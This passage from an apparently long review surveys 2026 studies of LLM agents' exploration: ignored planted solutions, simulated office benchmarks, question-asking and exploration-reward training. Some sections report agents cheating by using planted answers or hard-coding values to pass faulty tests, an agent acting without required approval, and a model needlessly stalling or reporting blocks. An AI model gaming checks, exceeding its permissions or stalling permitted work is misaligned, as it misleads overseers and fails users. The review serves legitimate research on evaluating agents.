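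The same agent was also inconsistent across attempts at the same task. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b had an interaction@1 of 37.1% and an interaction@10 of 82.5%, so on most tasks it interacted with the file in at least one of ten attempts. The two figures would be equal if it had always interacted with the file on some tasks and never on others.

"Discovery" means different things in different benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench, it can mean only that the agent saw the name solution.sh in a list of files, without being sure what the file contained. On AppWorld, the agent read a plain statement of what the command would return, so ignoring that information is much more striking.

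"Interaction" is also broad, because it counts any command that mentions the file. On SWE-Bench, gpt-oss-120b interacted with the solution in 17.4% of runs. If all of those runs had succeeded, and would otherwise have succeeded at the usual rate, the overall success rate would have risen by about 9 points. It rose by 1.0 point, from 45.9% to 46.9%. Either many of these agents looked at the answer without using it, or they mostly looked at it on tasks they would have solved anyway.

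### What made agents look

More reasoning made gpt-oss-120b much more likely to interact with the solution on Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench. In Terminal-Bench runs where the model saw the solution, it interacted with it 17.65% of the time at the low reasoning setting, 36.68% at medium and 45.69% at high. On SWE-Bench, its overall rate rose from 0.8% to 17.4%. On AppWorld, the rate stayed near zero at every setting. Keeping the model's earlier reasoning between turns helped in ARC-AGI-3 but not here. On Terminal-Bench, the interaction rate was 36% with the earlier reasoning and 40% without it.

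Agents with fewer tools also interacted with the solution more often. The table compares SWE-Bench agents that had only a command line with agents that also had a file-editing tool. The version of Command A in the table was trained on software repair.

| Model | Harness | Command line only | With editing tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | Terminus | 17.4% | 11.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | SWE-agent | 16.0% | 8.4% |
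| Command A | Terminus | 21.5% | 19.0% |
| Command A | SWE-agent | 11.1% | 5.4% |

Engländer and colleagues say that removing the editor roughly doubles the rate, but this is true only in SWE-agent. They suspect that an agent with an editor starts editing without first examining its surroundings.

Removing the editor is not much of a remedy, however, because the agent then solves far fewer tasks. On the original SWE-Bench, gpt-oss-120b in SWE-agent solved 50.8% of tasks with the editor and 5.8% without it. Engländer and colleagues report that the set-ups that maximize curiosity also perform best on the original benchmarks. Their prompt experiments support this, but their tool experiments are evidence against it.

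The prompt experiments used gpt-oss-120b on Terminal-Bench:

| Prompt | Interacted with the solution | Success on original tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23.1% | 40.0% |
| Also: explore first | 29.3% | 41.4% |
| Also: explore and be curious | 30.1% | 42.4% |
| Also: explore and reflect after each step | 30.6% | 42.9% |
| Also: explore and investigate every file found | 37.1% | 44.5% |

The last prompt was the default for all the main Terminal-Bench results, so when gpt-oss-120b left solution.sh unopened, it was also disobeying a direct instruction to examine every file it discovered. The basic prompt is closer to an ordinary request, and with it the agent interacted with the file in fewer than a quarter of runs. The prompts are hard to compare exactly because the reflection prompt, as printed in the paper, also includes the instruction to investigate every file, yet it led to a lower interaction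 rate than the default prompt. Either the printed prompt is wrong or the added text about reflection made the agent less likely to follow the instruction.

### Training on a narrow set of tasks

Engländer and colleagues fine-tuned Command A on different kinds of task and compared the results on AppWorld. The version trained on AppWorld tasks interacted with the solution in 3.7% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the version trained on a broader range of terminal tasks. Each figure averages three training runs, and all three training runs of the broader version had higher rates than any of the narrower version.

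They also argue that narrow training reduces the variety of solutions an agent tries. On the original AppWorld, the narrowly trained version succeeded more often on a single attempt (43.8% against 34.7%) but was slightly less likely to succeed at least once in ten attempts (62.0% against 64.3%). The second gap is only one or two tasks, and the results of individual training runs overlap, so this is weak evidence.

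Breadth mattered, but practice in the same kind of environment can evidently help too. On SWE-Bench, the version trained on software repair interacted with the solution in 21.5% of runs, compared with 14.8% for the version trained on terminal tasks.

Engländer and colleagues suggest that agents learn to ignore surprises because their training examples contain none. In a successful example, each result is roughly what the expert expected, so the model learns to fetch particular information and use it. For each training task, the researchers generated five runs with gpt-oss-120b and kept only the shortest successful one, which may have added to the problem because it tends to remove runs that spent steps exploring. Training with task reward can have a similar bias.

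They tried to restore the habit through training in three ways: choosing examples with exploratory opening moves, removing files partway through a run and then putting them back, and inserting misleading turns from which the model had to recover. None of these raised the interaction rate.

### Did they overlook the answer or decline to use it?

An agent that leaves a file called "solution" alone may be behaving well, since it could regard copying the answer as cheating or suspect a trap. To check, Engländer and colleagues had GLM-4.7 sort the runs in which an agent saw the solution but never interacted with it into five categories. They gave GLM-4.7 the agent's reasoning and actions from the three turns after each sighting.

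| Model | Benchmark | Never mentioned it | Mentioned it, did nothing | Preferred own approach | Suspected a trap | Planned to look, didn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | Terminal-Bench | 50.0% | 44.6% | 4.9% | 0% | 0.6% |
| | AppWorld | 78.3% | 21.0% | 0.7% | 0% | 0% |
| | SWE-Bench | 96.8% | 0.8% | 2.4% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-4.7 | Terminal-Bench | 75.7% | 19.5% | 1.8% | 0% | 3.1% |
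| | AppWorld | 99.6% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0% | 0% |
| | SWE-Bench | 98.5% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 0% | 0% |

No agent wrote that it suspected a trap. Refusing to cheat had no separate category but would fit best under preferring one's own approach, which never exceeded 4.9%. The researchers checked 50 classifications by hand and found the supporting evidence correct in all of them.

The paper's discussion goes further and states that the agents' reasoning never mentions the solutions they leave unused, but the table contradicts this. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b mentioned the file in half of those runs, so it often noticed the file but didn't treat it as worth opening. In the Venmo example, the agent also wrote the word "solution" before moving on.

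Written reasoning is an incomplete record of why a model acts, so an agent might decline to use an answer without saying so. When Engländer and colleagues put the Terminal-Bench answer in a file called README.md, gpt-oss-120b interacted with it in 37.5% of runs, almost exactly the rate for solution.sh. Opening a README is unlikely to seem like cheating, so concern about the file's name probably wasn't stopping many agents. A more inviting name didn't raise the rate on SWE-Bench either. A file labeled as the solution to this specific task, to be read first, had a rate of 7.0%, compared with 8.4% for SOLUTION.sh.

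They also tried giving gpt-oss-120b increasingly direct help on Terminal-Bench:

| What the agent got | Interacted with the file | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| No planted solution | – | 44.5% |
| solution.sh in the folder | 37.1% | 55.9% |
| The file, and a message on first seeing it asking whether any observation was relevant | 53.3% | 60.0% |
| The solution's text in its first thought | – | 61.7% |
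| The solution's text in the task prompt | – | 76.3% |
| The file, and an instruction to run it | 95.0% | 81.7% |

The message didn't name the file, so its effect suggests that many agents had not stopped to consider what they had seen. It could also have acted as permission to use the file, although the prompt had already told the agent to investigate everything. Engländer and colleagues take the last three rows as proof that the agent could use the information and lacked only the impulse to look. But the agent still failed 38% of the time when the whole solution was in what appeared to be its own first thought, so this model also had difficulty using the information.

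Agents also overlook information when using it would break no rule. *ACCORD* (2026) finds that in some of GPT-5-mini's failures on the ordinary AppWorld and on ALFWorld, a simulated household, the agent had already seen the information it needed but then took an action that contradicted it. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) examines the model's beliefs as well as its written reasoning in 100 ALFWorld cases where an agent neglected a new observation. After acting but before seeing the result, the agents typically held a strong but wrong belief about the situation. Seeing the result changed that belief only slightly, and the belief stayed wrong. This is good evidence that the agents failed to update, though only in cases selected because their reasoning had neglected the observation.

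In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had Claude annotate 95 failed runs by older multi-agent systems. In 68 of them, evidence contradicting the error appeared in the record before the run failed. The agents never mentioned that evidence in 41 runs, acknowledged it but carried on in 19, and acted on it in 7. The sample includes only failed runs, so it doesn't show how often agents normally use such evidence.

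A narrow request can also keep a model from mentioning something it can report. In *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) gave four models written radiology cases that combined a lung nodule with a life-threatening finding. When asked for all significant findings, the models reported the dangerous one almost every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o reported it in 8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48%. The models may have registered the finding and left it out because it was outside the request. Still, the comparison shows that a model can omit an important finding it is able to recognize, which fits the effect of the message in Engländer and colleagues' experiment.

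### Newer models often notice and decline

Nobody appears to have repeated solution injection on the strongest models of late 2026. The closest test, *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, September 2026), plants clues that lead to reference answers, but sets up each task so that using the answer is cheating. For instance, the agent may be competing to locate a photograph from visual clues while the image's metadata points to a file containing the coordinates. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer of these clues than GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and acted on fewer of those they found. Newer models therefore seem better at finding and using unexpected information, at least when the task is hard and a checker keeps rejecting their work.

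Whether agents use a planted solution depends heavily on what they think is allowed. GPT-6 Astra's average cheating score fell from 47% to 4% when the prompt included a sentence telling it to solve the problem itself and submit its own work. Claude Opus 5.5 scored only 11% without such a reminder. If these models left a planted solution alone, a low interaction rate would be weak evidence that they hadn't noticed it.

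*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) describes agents that noticed a chance to cheat and didn't take it. In its coding tasks, one test contradicts the instructions, for example by requiring the factorial of 5 to be 100 instead of 120. An agent can cheat by writing code that returns the wrong value to pass the test. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never did so in 240 episodes, and they told the user about the contradictory test in 238 of them.

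This kind of reporting has become more common. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which covers 44 model versions, found that in episodes without cheating, the share of final reports that flagged the faulty test rose from 54.6% for versions released before July 2026 to 87.2% for later ones. But a failing test is harder to miss than an extra file, because it blocks the agent from finishing the task.

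Solution injection on current models would therefore need a different kind of planted information. The researchers could plant something that nobody would object to the agent using, such as the note about Lisbon's separate ledger, and check both whether the agent opens the note and whether it mentions what it found.

### What counts as curiosity

In November 2026, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, argued that researchers use the word "curiosity" too loosely. In reinforcement learning, it has long meant that an agent tries to improve its predictions about the world and chooses actions for that purpose. A language model's weights stay fixed during a run. Sampling more varied answers or adding text to the context changes what the model produces, but in their view it doesn't make the agent curious. They want to reserve the word for systems that meet the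 first four of these commitments, with the fifth added for open-ended work:

| Commitment | What it requires | Proposed test |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the environment | The agent predicts how the environment will respond to its actions | Compare its predictions with the actual responses |
| Update from interaction | New observations improve those predictions during the run | Check that its errors fall more than those of an agent that did not get the observations |
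| Act to learn | The agent prefers actions that should improve its predictions | Offer actions of similar value to the task, and see whether it picks the more informative one |
| Retain the improvement | What it learns outlasts the context window | Clear the context but keep the stored memory, and test its predictions again |
| Choose what to investigate | The agent decides for itself what is worth predicting | None |

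The second part of the test of acting to learn is that the preference should disappear when researchers remove the signal that rewards learning. The commitments apply to the whole system, so the predictions can be stored outside the model, for example in a list of written hypotheses.

Amayuelas and colleagues discuss three objections. The first is that a model already learns from its context, since its predictions improve as the history grows. They grant that this can satisfy the first two commitments, but it doesn't make the model choose actions for what they will teach it, and the improvement is lost when the text leaves the context window. The second is that agents with tools already interact with their environment. They reply that interaction is necessary but not enough, and cite Engländer and colleagues' finding that agents fail to act on what they discover. The third is that reinforcement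 learning does change the weights. They answer that these changes normally happen between runs, too late to help an agent respond to what it has just seen.

The solution-injection results are not enough to support the reply about tools, because Engländer and colleagues measured whether agents opened a file, not whether their predictions improved. Other experiments suggest that predictions can improve. In AlienCode, agents that could run programs generally improved far more than those that only thought for longer. That comparison is close to the proposed test of updating, although the tasks mostly required writing programs rather than predicting outputs.

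Schema, the harness that has an agent model an ARC-AGI-3 game as a program, comes even closer to the full definition, since its design appears to meet the first four commitments. Amayuelas and colleagues call current agents' exploration "stochastic", which doesn't describe Schema well, though nobody has run the proposed tests on it. They also accept that when the relevant computation may be hidden inside a model, one should conclude only that curiosity has not been demonstrated. Their main claim, that current agents do not explore curiously, is less cautious.

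The definition exposes a problem with the term "environmental curiosity", because an agent that mechanically opens every file would get a perfect interaction score without predicting anything. The prompt with the highest interaction rate contained almost exactly that instruction. However, changing the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are, barely affected how often gpt-oss-120b interacted with the solution. This supports the argument that more varied sampling doesn't make an agent investigate.

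The two definitions also differ on relevance. Engländer and colleagues consider only observations relevant to the task. Under the other definition, an agent on the shared drive could meet the first four commitments while studying how the marketing department names its photographs, without ever finding the Lisbon ledger. Amayuelas and colleagues list how to balance learning with the assigned task as an open problem.

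## Seeking missing information in simulated office work

An agent that ignored a planted solution could still do its task, but a new employee often needs information that the instructions leave out and everyone else at the company already knows. *The Agent's First Day* (Fu, Mei and colleagues, 2026) introduces Trainee-Bench, which tests agents in the role of an intern. The agent gets its tasks but not all the information they require. Unlike an agent looking for the rules of a game, the intern has to realize that something is missing, and it can explore by asking a person as well as by opening files.

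### How a working day is built

Each of the 50 scenarios is a simulated working day with two to six tasks. A program builds it as follows:

1. It draws tasks at random from 181 templates, such as auditing transactions or planning an event.
2. It fills each template with random names, files and numbers, so an agent can't rely on remembered answers.
3. It writes an instruction for the agent and withholds the clues, which may be manuals, passwords or spoken instructions. The clues go into files or into the prompts of simulated colleagues.
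4. It spreads the tasks over the day and gives them deadlines. Some interrupt other work, such as a meeting at a fixed time, and a new task may come up only during the meeting.

Exploring also takes time. In the benchmark's code, KnowledgeXLab's *EvoEnv*, every tool call moves a simulated clock forward.

In one task, the agent, under the name Alice Smith, has to plan a week of advertising that reaches as many college students in Beijing as possible on a $10,000 budget. It asks Sarah Thomas, a simulated marketing manager, to suggest the most effective channels. Her prompt allows only set replies, so instead of naming channels she sends the location of the Ads Strategy Handbook on the company's cloud disk. If the agent asks for the data, she also gives the location of the channel list and of heatmaps showing where the target users are. The agent then has to read the heatmaps, calculate each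 channel's cost and reach, and choose the best combination within the budget.

The agent asked Sarah for the answer and she replied with the manual, so it didn't need to ask a good question here. When it later told her it was having trouble downloading the handbooks for a sales data task, she sent the exact location of that manual too.

Other tasks require a chain of questions. An agent that finds the company website's database almost full has to ask the human resources department who maintains the site, discuss the problem with that person, and get an authorization code from an engineering manager.

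### Scores, and what they say about exploration

A task has several checkpoints, such as asking for the authorization code. The checkpoint score is the average share of checkpoints passed, so it gives partial credit, while the success rate counts only completed tasks.

| Model | Success rate | Checkpoint score | Tool calls per scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 45% | 0.72 | 79 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 35% | 0.63 | 232 |
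| MiniMax-M2.5 | 27% | 0.65 | 91 |
| Claude-4-Sonnet | 23% | 0.59 | 75 |
| GPT-5.1 | 23% | 0.49 | 62 |
| Grok-4 | 20% | 0.54 | 95 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 14% | 0.37 | 68 |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 0.38 | 51 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 13% | 0.32 | 105 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 4% | 0.13 | 23 |

The paper's text lists Gemini-3-Flash as the best model, at 35%, because it covers the original seven models from January 2026. GLM-5, MiniMax-M2.5 and DeepSeek-R1 were added to the table later. The 35% may also be slightly too low, because Gemini-3-Flash succeeded at 36% to 50% of tasks regardless of how many it had per day. If the figures come from the same runs, its overall rate should be at least 36%.

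The later results don't support Fu and colleagues' view that reliable work requires a lot of interaction, for which they took Gemini-3-Flash's many tool calls as evidence. GLM-5 did better than Gemini-3-Flash with a third as many calls, and DeepSeek-R1 made more calls than GLM-5 but completed far fewer tasks.

They also grouped the tasks into four types of work. The table gives each model's checkpoint score for each type, and the last column shows where active exploration ranks among the four.

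| Model | Information extraction | Time management | Active exploration | Modeling and optimization | Rank of exploration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.64 | Last |
| Claude-4-Sonnet | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.64 | Last |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.41 | Last |
| Grok-4 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.44 | Third |
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.25 | Third |
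| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.34 | 0.20 | Third |

Active exploration was a relative weakness for all six models, but scores in other categories also depend on it. Completing missing sales data counts as information extraction and the advertising plan counts as optimization, although Sarah has the manuals for both. An agent that never asks for help would therefore lose points in those categories too.

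The drop in success from easy to hard tasks is also difficult to interpret. Hard tasks hide more information, but they also take more steps, and some require the agent to write an optimization program. Success fell from 46% to 32% for Gemini-3-Flash, from 37% to 8% for both Claude-4-Sonnet and GPT-5.1, from 34% to 7% for Grok-4, and from 26% to 3% for GPT-4o.

### Worse on the second day

Fu and colleagues next tested whether agents learn from a day at work. On the second day, the agent had the same types of task in the same order, with new names and numbers. Between the two days, it got feedback on each checkpoint it had missed, and it used that feedback and its record of the first day to write lessons for itself. For the website task, the feedback included an instruction to ask human resources who maintains the site.

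| Model | Tasks | Day 1 | Day 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | All | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| | Easy | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| | Hard | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | All | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| | Easy | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| | Hard | 0.21 | 0.24 |

Fu and colleagues explain that a lesson from one missed checkpoint may not help with the next failure. For example, an agent might fail to find out who maintains the website on the first day, and write down that it should ask human resources. On the second day it asks and finds the right person, so the lesson was correct, but it misses a different checkpoint because it forgets to request the authorization code. Easy tasks produce few lessons because the agent misses few checkpoints, and Fu and colleagues suggest that such limited experience can mislead it.

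This explains why the lessons might not help much, but it doesn't explain the drop in scores as well, since an agent that now asks human resources should still pass one more checkpoint than before. No comparison group worked the second day without lessons, so the scores may have fallen because that day's tasks were harder. Both models lost more than 0.1 on easy tasks, which fits either explanation. DeepSeek-R1's figures also look inconsistent, since its overall score on the second day is higher than its scores on both easy and hard tasks.

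### What the hints supplied

Fu and colleagues gave GPT-4o increasingly useful hints on hard tasks to find out how much better an agent could do with help. Its checkpoint score rose from 0.24 without hints to 0.48, 0.76 and 0.83 as the hints improved. Repeated attempts to learn from its own experience raised the score only from 0.20 to 0.24. Fu and colleagues take the difference as evidence that the agent explores poorly and uses its experience poorly.

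The hints gave the agent much more than missing information, as the paper's two example tasks show:

| Advertising hint | Score | Event-planning hint | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.31 | None | 0.17 |
| The correct user density figures | 0.62 | The valid dates and all the data files | 0.72 |
| Treat the task as a knapsack problem | 0.85 | Which data to use, and how to calculate distances | 0.72 |
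| Both of the above | 1.00 | The full strategy for finding the best plan | 0.72 |

A knapsack problem involves choosing the most valuable set of items that fits within a limit, here the advertising budget. Knowing this is part of planning, not exploration. The density figures don't test exploration either, because the agent already had the heatmaps but misread them.

Only the first event-planning hint could have replaced exploration, since it supplied files that the agent would otherwise have had to find. But it also gave the valid dates, which the agent was supposed to work out from a calendar, and choosing an invalid date was the main reason it had failed. Averaged over the two tasks, all the hints together added 0.62 to the score, and this one accounts for 0.28. So exploration explains at most about 45% of the gain in these examples, and possibly very little of it. (The two tasks average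 0.24 without hints, like the published result, but 0.67 with the first hint instead of 0.48, so the published scores may include other tasks or runs.)

A better test would have supplied the withheld clues and nothing else. Results from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, are also a poor guide to what agents can do now.

### Supplying only the missing facts

In April, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) ran a test close to that better one, with stronger models, in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*. They removed or obscured three to five facts in each coding or database task, such as how long a "quick" pit stop may last. The agent could get these facts only by asking a simulated person. The table compares this setup with giving the agent every fact at the start. A task counts as solved if any of three attempts succeeded.

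| Model | Database, all facts | Database, has to ask | Software, all facts | Software, has to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

The models could do most of the tasks once they had the facts, so their main problem was failing to get the facts. But the drop exaggerates how bad they were at asking, because one missing fact is enough to fail a task. An agent that asks about each of four gaps 80% of the time will cover all four in only 41% of tasks.

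The agents also had to explore their environment before they knew what to ask. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked for 61% of the missing information when it could inspect the database, but 11% when it had only the instructions.

### Asking the wrong questions

Later models ask more questions, but not always the right ones. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested four models in November on 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles. A simulated operator knew facts that were missing from the company's records. The researchers used a solver to calculate whether each fact would change the best plan. In one task, the requirement that vehicle 1 be back by 10:00 changes the best plan, but a similar limit on vehicle 2 does not.

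On a scale where 0 is the best plan and 1 is an unworkable one, GPT-6.1 Sol's first plans averaged 0.03 when it had every fact and 0.60 when it had to ask. It did the best of the four models, but 58% of its first plans were unworkable when it had to ask. Sol and the two other models that regularly asked questions were not very good at telling which answers could change the plan. They uncovered facts that mattered only 5 to 12 percentage points more often than similar facts that didn't. On one group of larger tasks, Sol asked about 11 questions per run but learned 37% of the facts that mattered.

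The operator's rules made the test harder than many real conversations. It answered only questions about specific things, so the agent learned nothing by asking "any other constraints?", although a real dispatcher might well have mentioned vehicle 1. But real people also leave out facts that simulated colleagues usually supply. When Tang and colleagues had 19 participants play the operator and an agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of the participants' replies left out the fact that would correct it, compared with 7% for an ordinary simulated operator. Trainee-Bench is probably easier than a real office in this respect, because colleagues like Sarah reply to a vague request with an exact file location.

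### Asking when the answer is already there

GPT-6.1 Sol had the opposite problem in a test from *AutoBuddy* (Chen, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues, 2026). The agent gets no instructions. It reads an employee's mail, chats, calendar and files, works out which tasks the employee still has to do, and does them. Sol found 98.9% of the 120 tasks, the most of the 17 models tested in November. But it stopped to ask a question or reported that it was blocked on 41.0% of the tasks it found, compared with 7.3% for Claude Opus 5.5. Sol scored 0.54 overall, and Opus 5.5 scored 0.70.

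Some of these questions were clearly unnecessary. On three tasks about a ledger of risks, Sol stopped to ask in every run, while Opus 5.5 got full marks in all nine of its attempts. However, the scoring is harsh on questions in general, because each task allows only one session and nobody replies. In an office, a needless question would usually delay the work by a few minutes rather than make the whole task fail.

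Weaker models still failed at an earlier stage. Claude Haiku 4.5 missed about half the tasks and often took on requests meant for a colleague. For the strongest models, noticing that there is work to do is no longer the main difficulty in this test.

### Missing permission

Sometimes the agent lacks someone's approval. In *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026), an agent plays a television programming director who has to move an advertiser's show. It must not offer the advertiser a new slot until the sales manager agrees in writing. Nobody tells the agent this rule, but it can find it in the advertiser's contract, which is among the agent's files. In three runs, Astra 6.2 did everything correctly once and offered a slot without approval twice.

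This inconsistency was common. Astra 6.2 had the best results on the 100-task benchmark. Of the 94 tasks on which all three of its runs could be graded, it solved 84.0% at least once but only 50.0% every time. The 11 models tested passed 92.8% of the checks on technical work, such as updating a schedule correctly, but 69.7% of those that depended on the agent's relationship to other people.

More reasoning reduced failures to take a required action by 30%, but failures to avoid a forbidden one by only 10%. An agent that lacks a file or a password will often get stuck, which gives it a reason to look for what is missing. An agent that lacks permission to send an email can still send it, so it has to think of checking first.

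## Rewarding coverage to train agents to explore

Most of the remedies described so far change the prompt or the harness. In *Look Before You Leap* (May 2026), Ye and colleagues instead changed the model by rewarding it for exploring during training. They aimed to reduce premature exploitation, which means committing to a plan too early. For example, an agent may open "march_payments", add up the column and report the total, or assume that a familiar-looking tool takes the usual arguments.

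### Counting what an agent has found

A program has to measure exploration to reward it. Exploration Checkpoint Coverage measures it as the share of listed facts about an environment that an agent uncovers in a run. If the list has ten facts and the agent uncovers four, its coverage is 0.4.

The facts cover the places the agent can reach, the objects it can use, and the actions that work. A program compiles them from the environment's internal state, which the agent never sees. Ye and colleagues used three text environments: ALFWorld, a simulated household; ScienceWorld, where the agent does simple experiments; and TextCraft, where it makes items from recipes. A place counts once the agent receives its description, and an action counts once the agent carries it out successfully. An object counts once it appears in the environment's response when the agent examines or uses it. The program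 checks these conditions by matching text, so no language model has to judge how well the agent explored.

### One training update

Ye and colleagues trained with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method from the March example, which compares several runs of the same task. The model is told to explore but given no task. It makes eight runs in the same environment, and each run's reward is its coverage. A run's advantage is its reward relative to the group's. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from a fixed reference copy.

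Suppose a group has four runs, with coverage 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6. The average is 0.4. The squared deviations are 0.04, 0, 0 and 0.04, which average 0.02, so the standard deviation is √0.02, or about 0.141. Each run's advantage is its difference from the average divided by the standard deviation.

| Run | Coverage | Difference from average | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −1.41 |
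| 2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.6 | +0.2 | +1.41 |

The model becomes more likely to act as it did in run 4 and less likely to act as it did in run 1. Unlike task reward, coverage can show which run got further even when no run would have completed a task.

As with task reward, though, every action in a run gets the same credit, whether or not it was useful. Runs 2 and 3 get no credit even if they found completely different things. Because the algorithm divides by the standard deviation, coverages of 0.39, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.41 would produce the same four advantages, so a difference due mostly to luck can change the model as much as a real one.

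### What happens when models are asked to explore

Before training any model to explore, Ye and colleagues tested how well existing models explored. Each agent had up to 100 steps and could stop at any time. They prompted it to try different actions, assume nothing, and trust its observations over its expectations. The agent then wrote a summary, and Qwen3-4B, a small open model, received it before attempting tasks in the same environment. The last column shows how much the summary changed Qwen3-4B's success rate, in percentage points.

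| Model | Average coverage | Average steps | Effect of the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.2% | 50 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on task reward | 12.6% | 9 | −1.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.5% | 43 | −2.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on task reward | 18.8% | 31 | −0.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.9% | 62 | −1.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | 36 | +2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5% | 86 | +8.6 |

Training on task reward alone lowered the coverage of both Qwen models by about 10 points. Ye and colleagues conclude that it encourages narrow behavior at the expense of exploring. Some of the drop may occur because a model trained only on prompts with a task doesn't know what to do without one and stops early, even if it is able to explore. The trained Qwen2.5-7B stopped after nine steps on average, and in one example a model trained only on tasks looked around a bedroom once and answered "done". Stopping early doesn't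 explain all the results, because in ALFWorld the trained Qwen3-4B took almost twice as many steps as the untrained one (35.5 against 19.2) and still found slightly less.

Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, covered 89.5% with the same prompt and limit. Poor exploration is therefore a weakness of some language models, here open ones with 4 to 8 billion parameters, but not all language models, and training on task reward can make it worse. The comparison can't show why Opus 4.5 did better, because the models differ in size, data and training. It shows only that Opus 4.5 explores well when told to. Its successor, Opus 4.6, scored 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3, so exploring a household thoroughly through text doesn't guarantee that a model can work out a game whose rules aren't explained.

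The last column suggests a limit to how much exploration can help. In ALFWorld, Opus 4.5 uncovered 96.8% of the listed facts, but its summaries raised Qwen3-4B's success rate only from 30.9% to 37.2%. Either the summaries left out what Qwen3-4B needed or, more likely, the model could not make good use of them.

### Alternating tasks and exploration

During training, the model does one exploration run for every five task runs. It is rewarded for coverage in exploration runs and for success in task runs. When deployed, the trained agent first explores for a fixed number of steps without a task and writes a summary. It then receives the task with the summary in its prompt.

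| Training | Qwen3-4B, straight to the task | Qwen3-4B, explores first | Qwen2.5-7B, straight to the task | Qwen2.5-7B, explores first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.4% | 21.2% | 24.9% | 24.2% |
| Tasks only | 73.9% | 73.5% | 68.4% | 67.4% |
| Exploration only | 48.7% | 52.1% | 39.0% | 43.1% |
| Both | 77.2% | 79.5% | 70.9% | 73.1% |

Training Qwen3-4B this way and having it explore before starting the task raised its average success rate from 73.9% to 79.5%. Training alone added 3.3 points when the agent went straight to the task, and exploring first added the other 2.3. The total gain varied a lot between environments: 8.1 points in ALFWorld, 6.8 in TextCraft and only 2.0 in ScienceWorld, which had the most room to improve.

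The training result is fairly convincing. Every batch had the same number of runs, so the agent trained on both tasks and exploration had a sixth fewer task runs than the agent trained on tasks alone, and it still did better. The result for exploring before attempting the task is less convincing, because the exploring agent gets extra steps in the environment. A fairer comparison would let the other agent use the same number of extra steps for a practice attempt. The ALFWorld score in the main results may also be slightly too high, because Ye and colleagues chose the 5:1 ratio of task runs to exploration runs by comparing six mixtures on ALFWorld, then reported the best mixture's score.

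Perhaps the most surprising result is in the third row, where rewarding Qwen3-4B only for coverage more than doubled its success rate. The model probably learned which commands work and which steps must come first, such as opening a drawer before taking something out of it. But coverage is sometimes close to the task. In TextCraft, where the model's success rate rose from 34.1% to 70.3%, the listed actions include the crafting recipes, so an agent rewarded for trying them is also practicing the task.

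In the failed runs that Ye and colleagues examined, the agent trained on tasks alone repeated actions 63.4% of the time, against 24.9% for the agent trained on both. The first agent never recovered from an error, while the second recovered from 20.1% of its errors. In one failure, the task was to cool a mug and put it on the coffee machine. The agent found the mug but spent its last five steps trying to cool it with a fridge it wasn't next to, and got "Nothing happens" each time. The two agents did not fail the same set of tasks, but the differences are large enough that this is unlikely to explain them.

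If the trained agent has learned to look for things instead of memorizing where they are, it should cope better when the household changes. Ye and colleagues made three altered versions of ALFWorld, each with all 274 test tasks. One moves the objects, so that a mug usually found on the counter may be in a bedroom drawer. One changes what an action requires, for example by closing a container that normally starts open. One adds distracting objects that resemble the right one. The agent trained only on tasks did substantially worse in the altered versions. The agent trained on both tasks and exploration, and allowed to explore first, had the highest success rate and the smallest drop. This is better evidence of adaptation than the main results, although the altered households still use the same commands and kinds of task.

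### When exploring first makes things worse

Exploring first lowered the average success rate of both untrained models and both models trained only on tasks. Ye and colleagues also tested Qwen3-4B with summaries from trained explorers that had been limited to ten steps. Its success rate fell whichever explorer had written the summaries.

In the two-option example at the start, failed exploration was harmful because it used up a step. Here the exploration steps don't count against the task, so the harm must come from the summary. The model that stopped after one look at the bedroom still wrote a summary. It listed the furniture and stated that objects "can be picked up, moved, examined, or processed", but didn't name any of the objects. All of this was either visible at a glance or guessed from general knowledge, but in the prompt for the next task it would look like the result of an investigation.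 The agent trained to explore spent 49 steps in the same room and covered 87% of the list. It found, for example, that it could carry only one object at a time and examine only an object it was holding.

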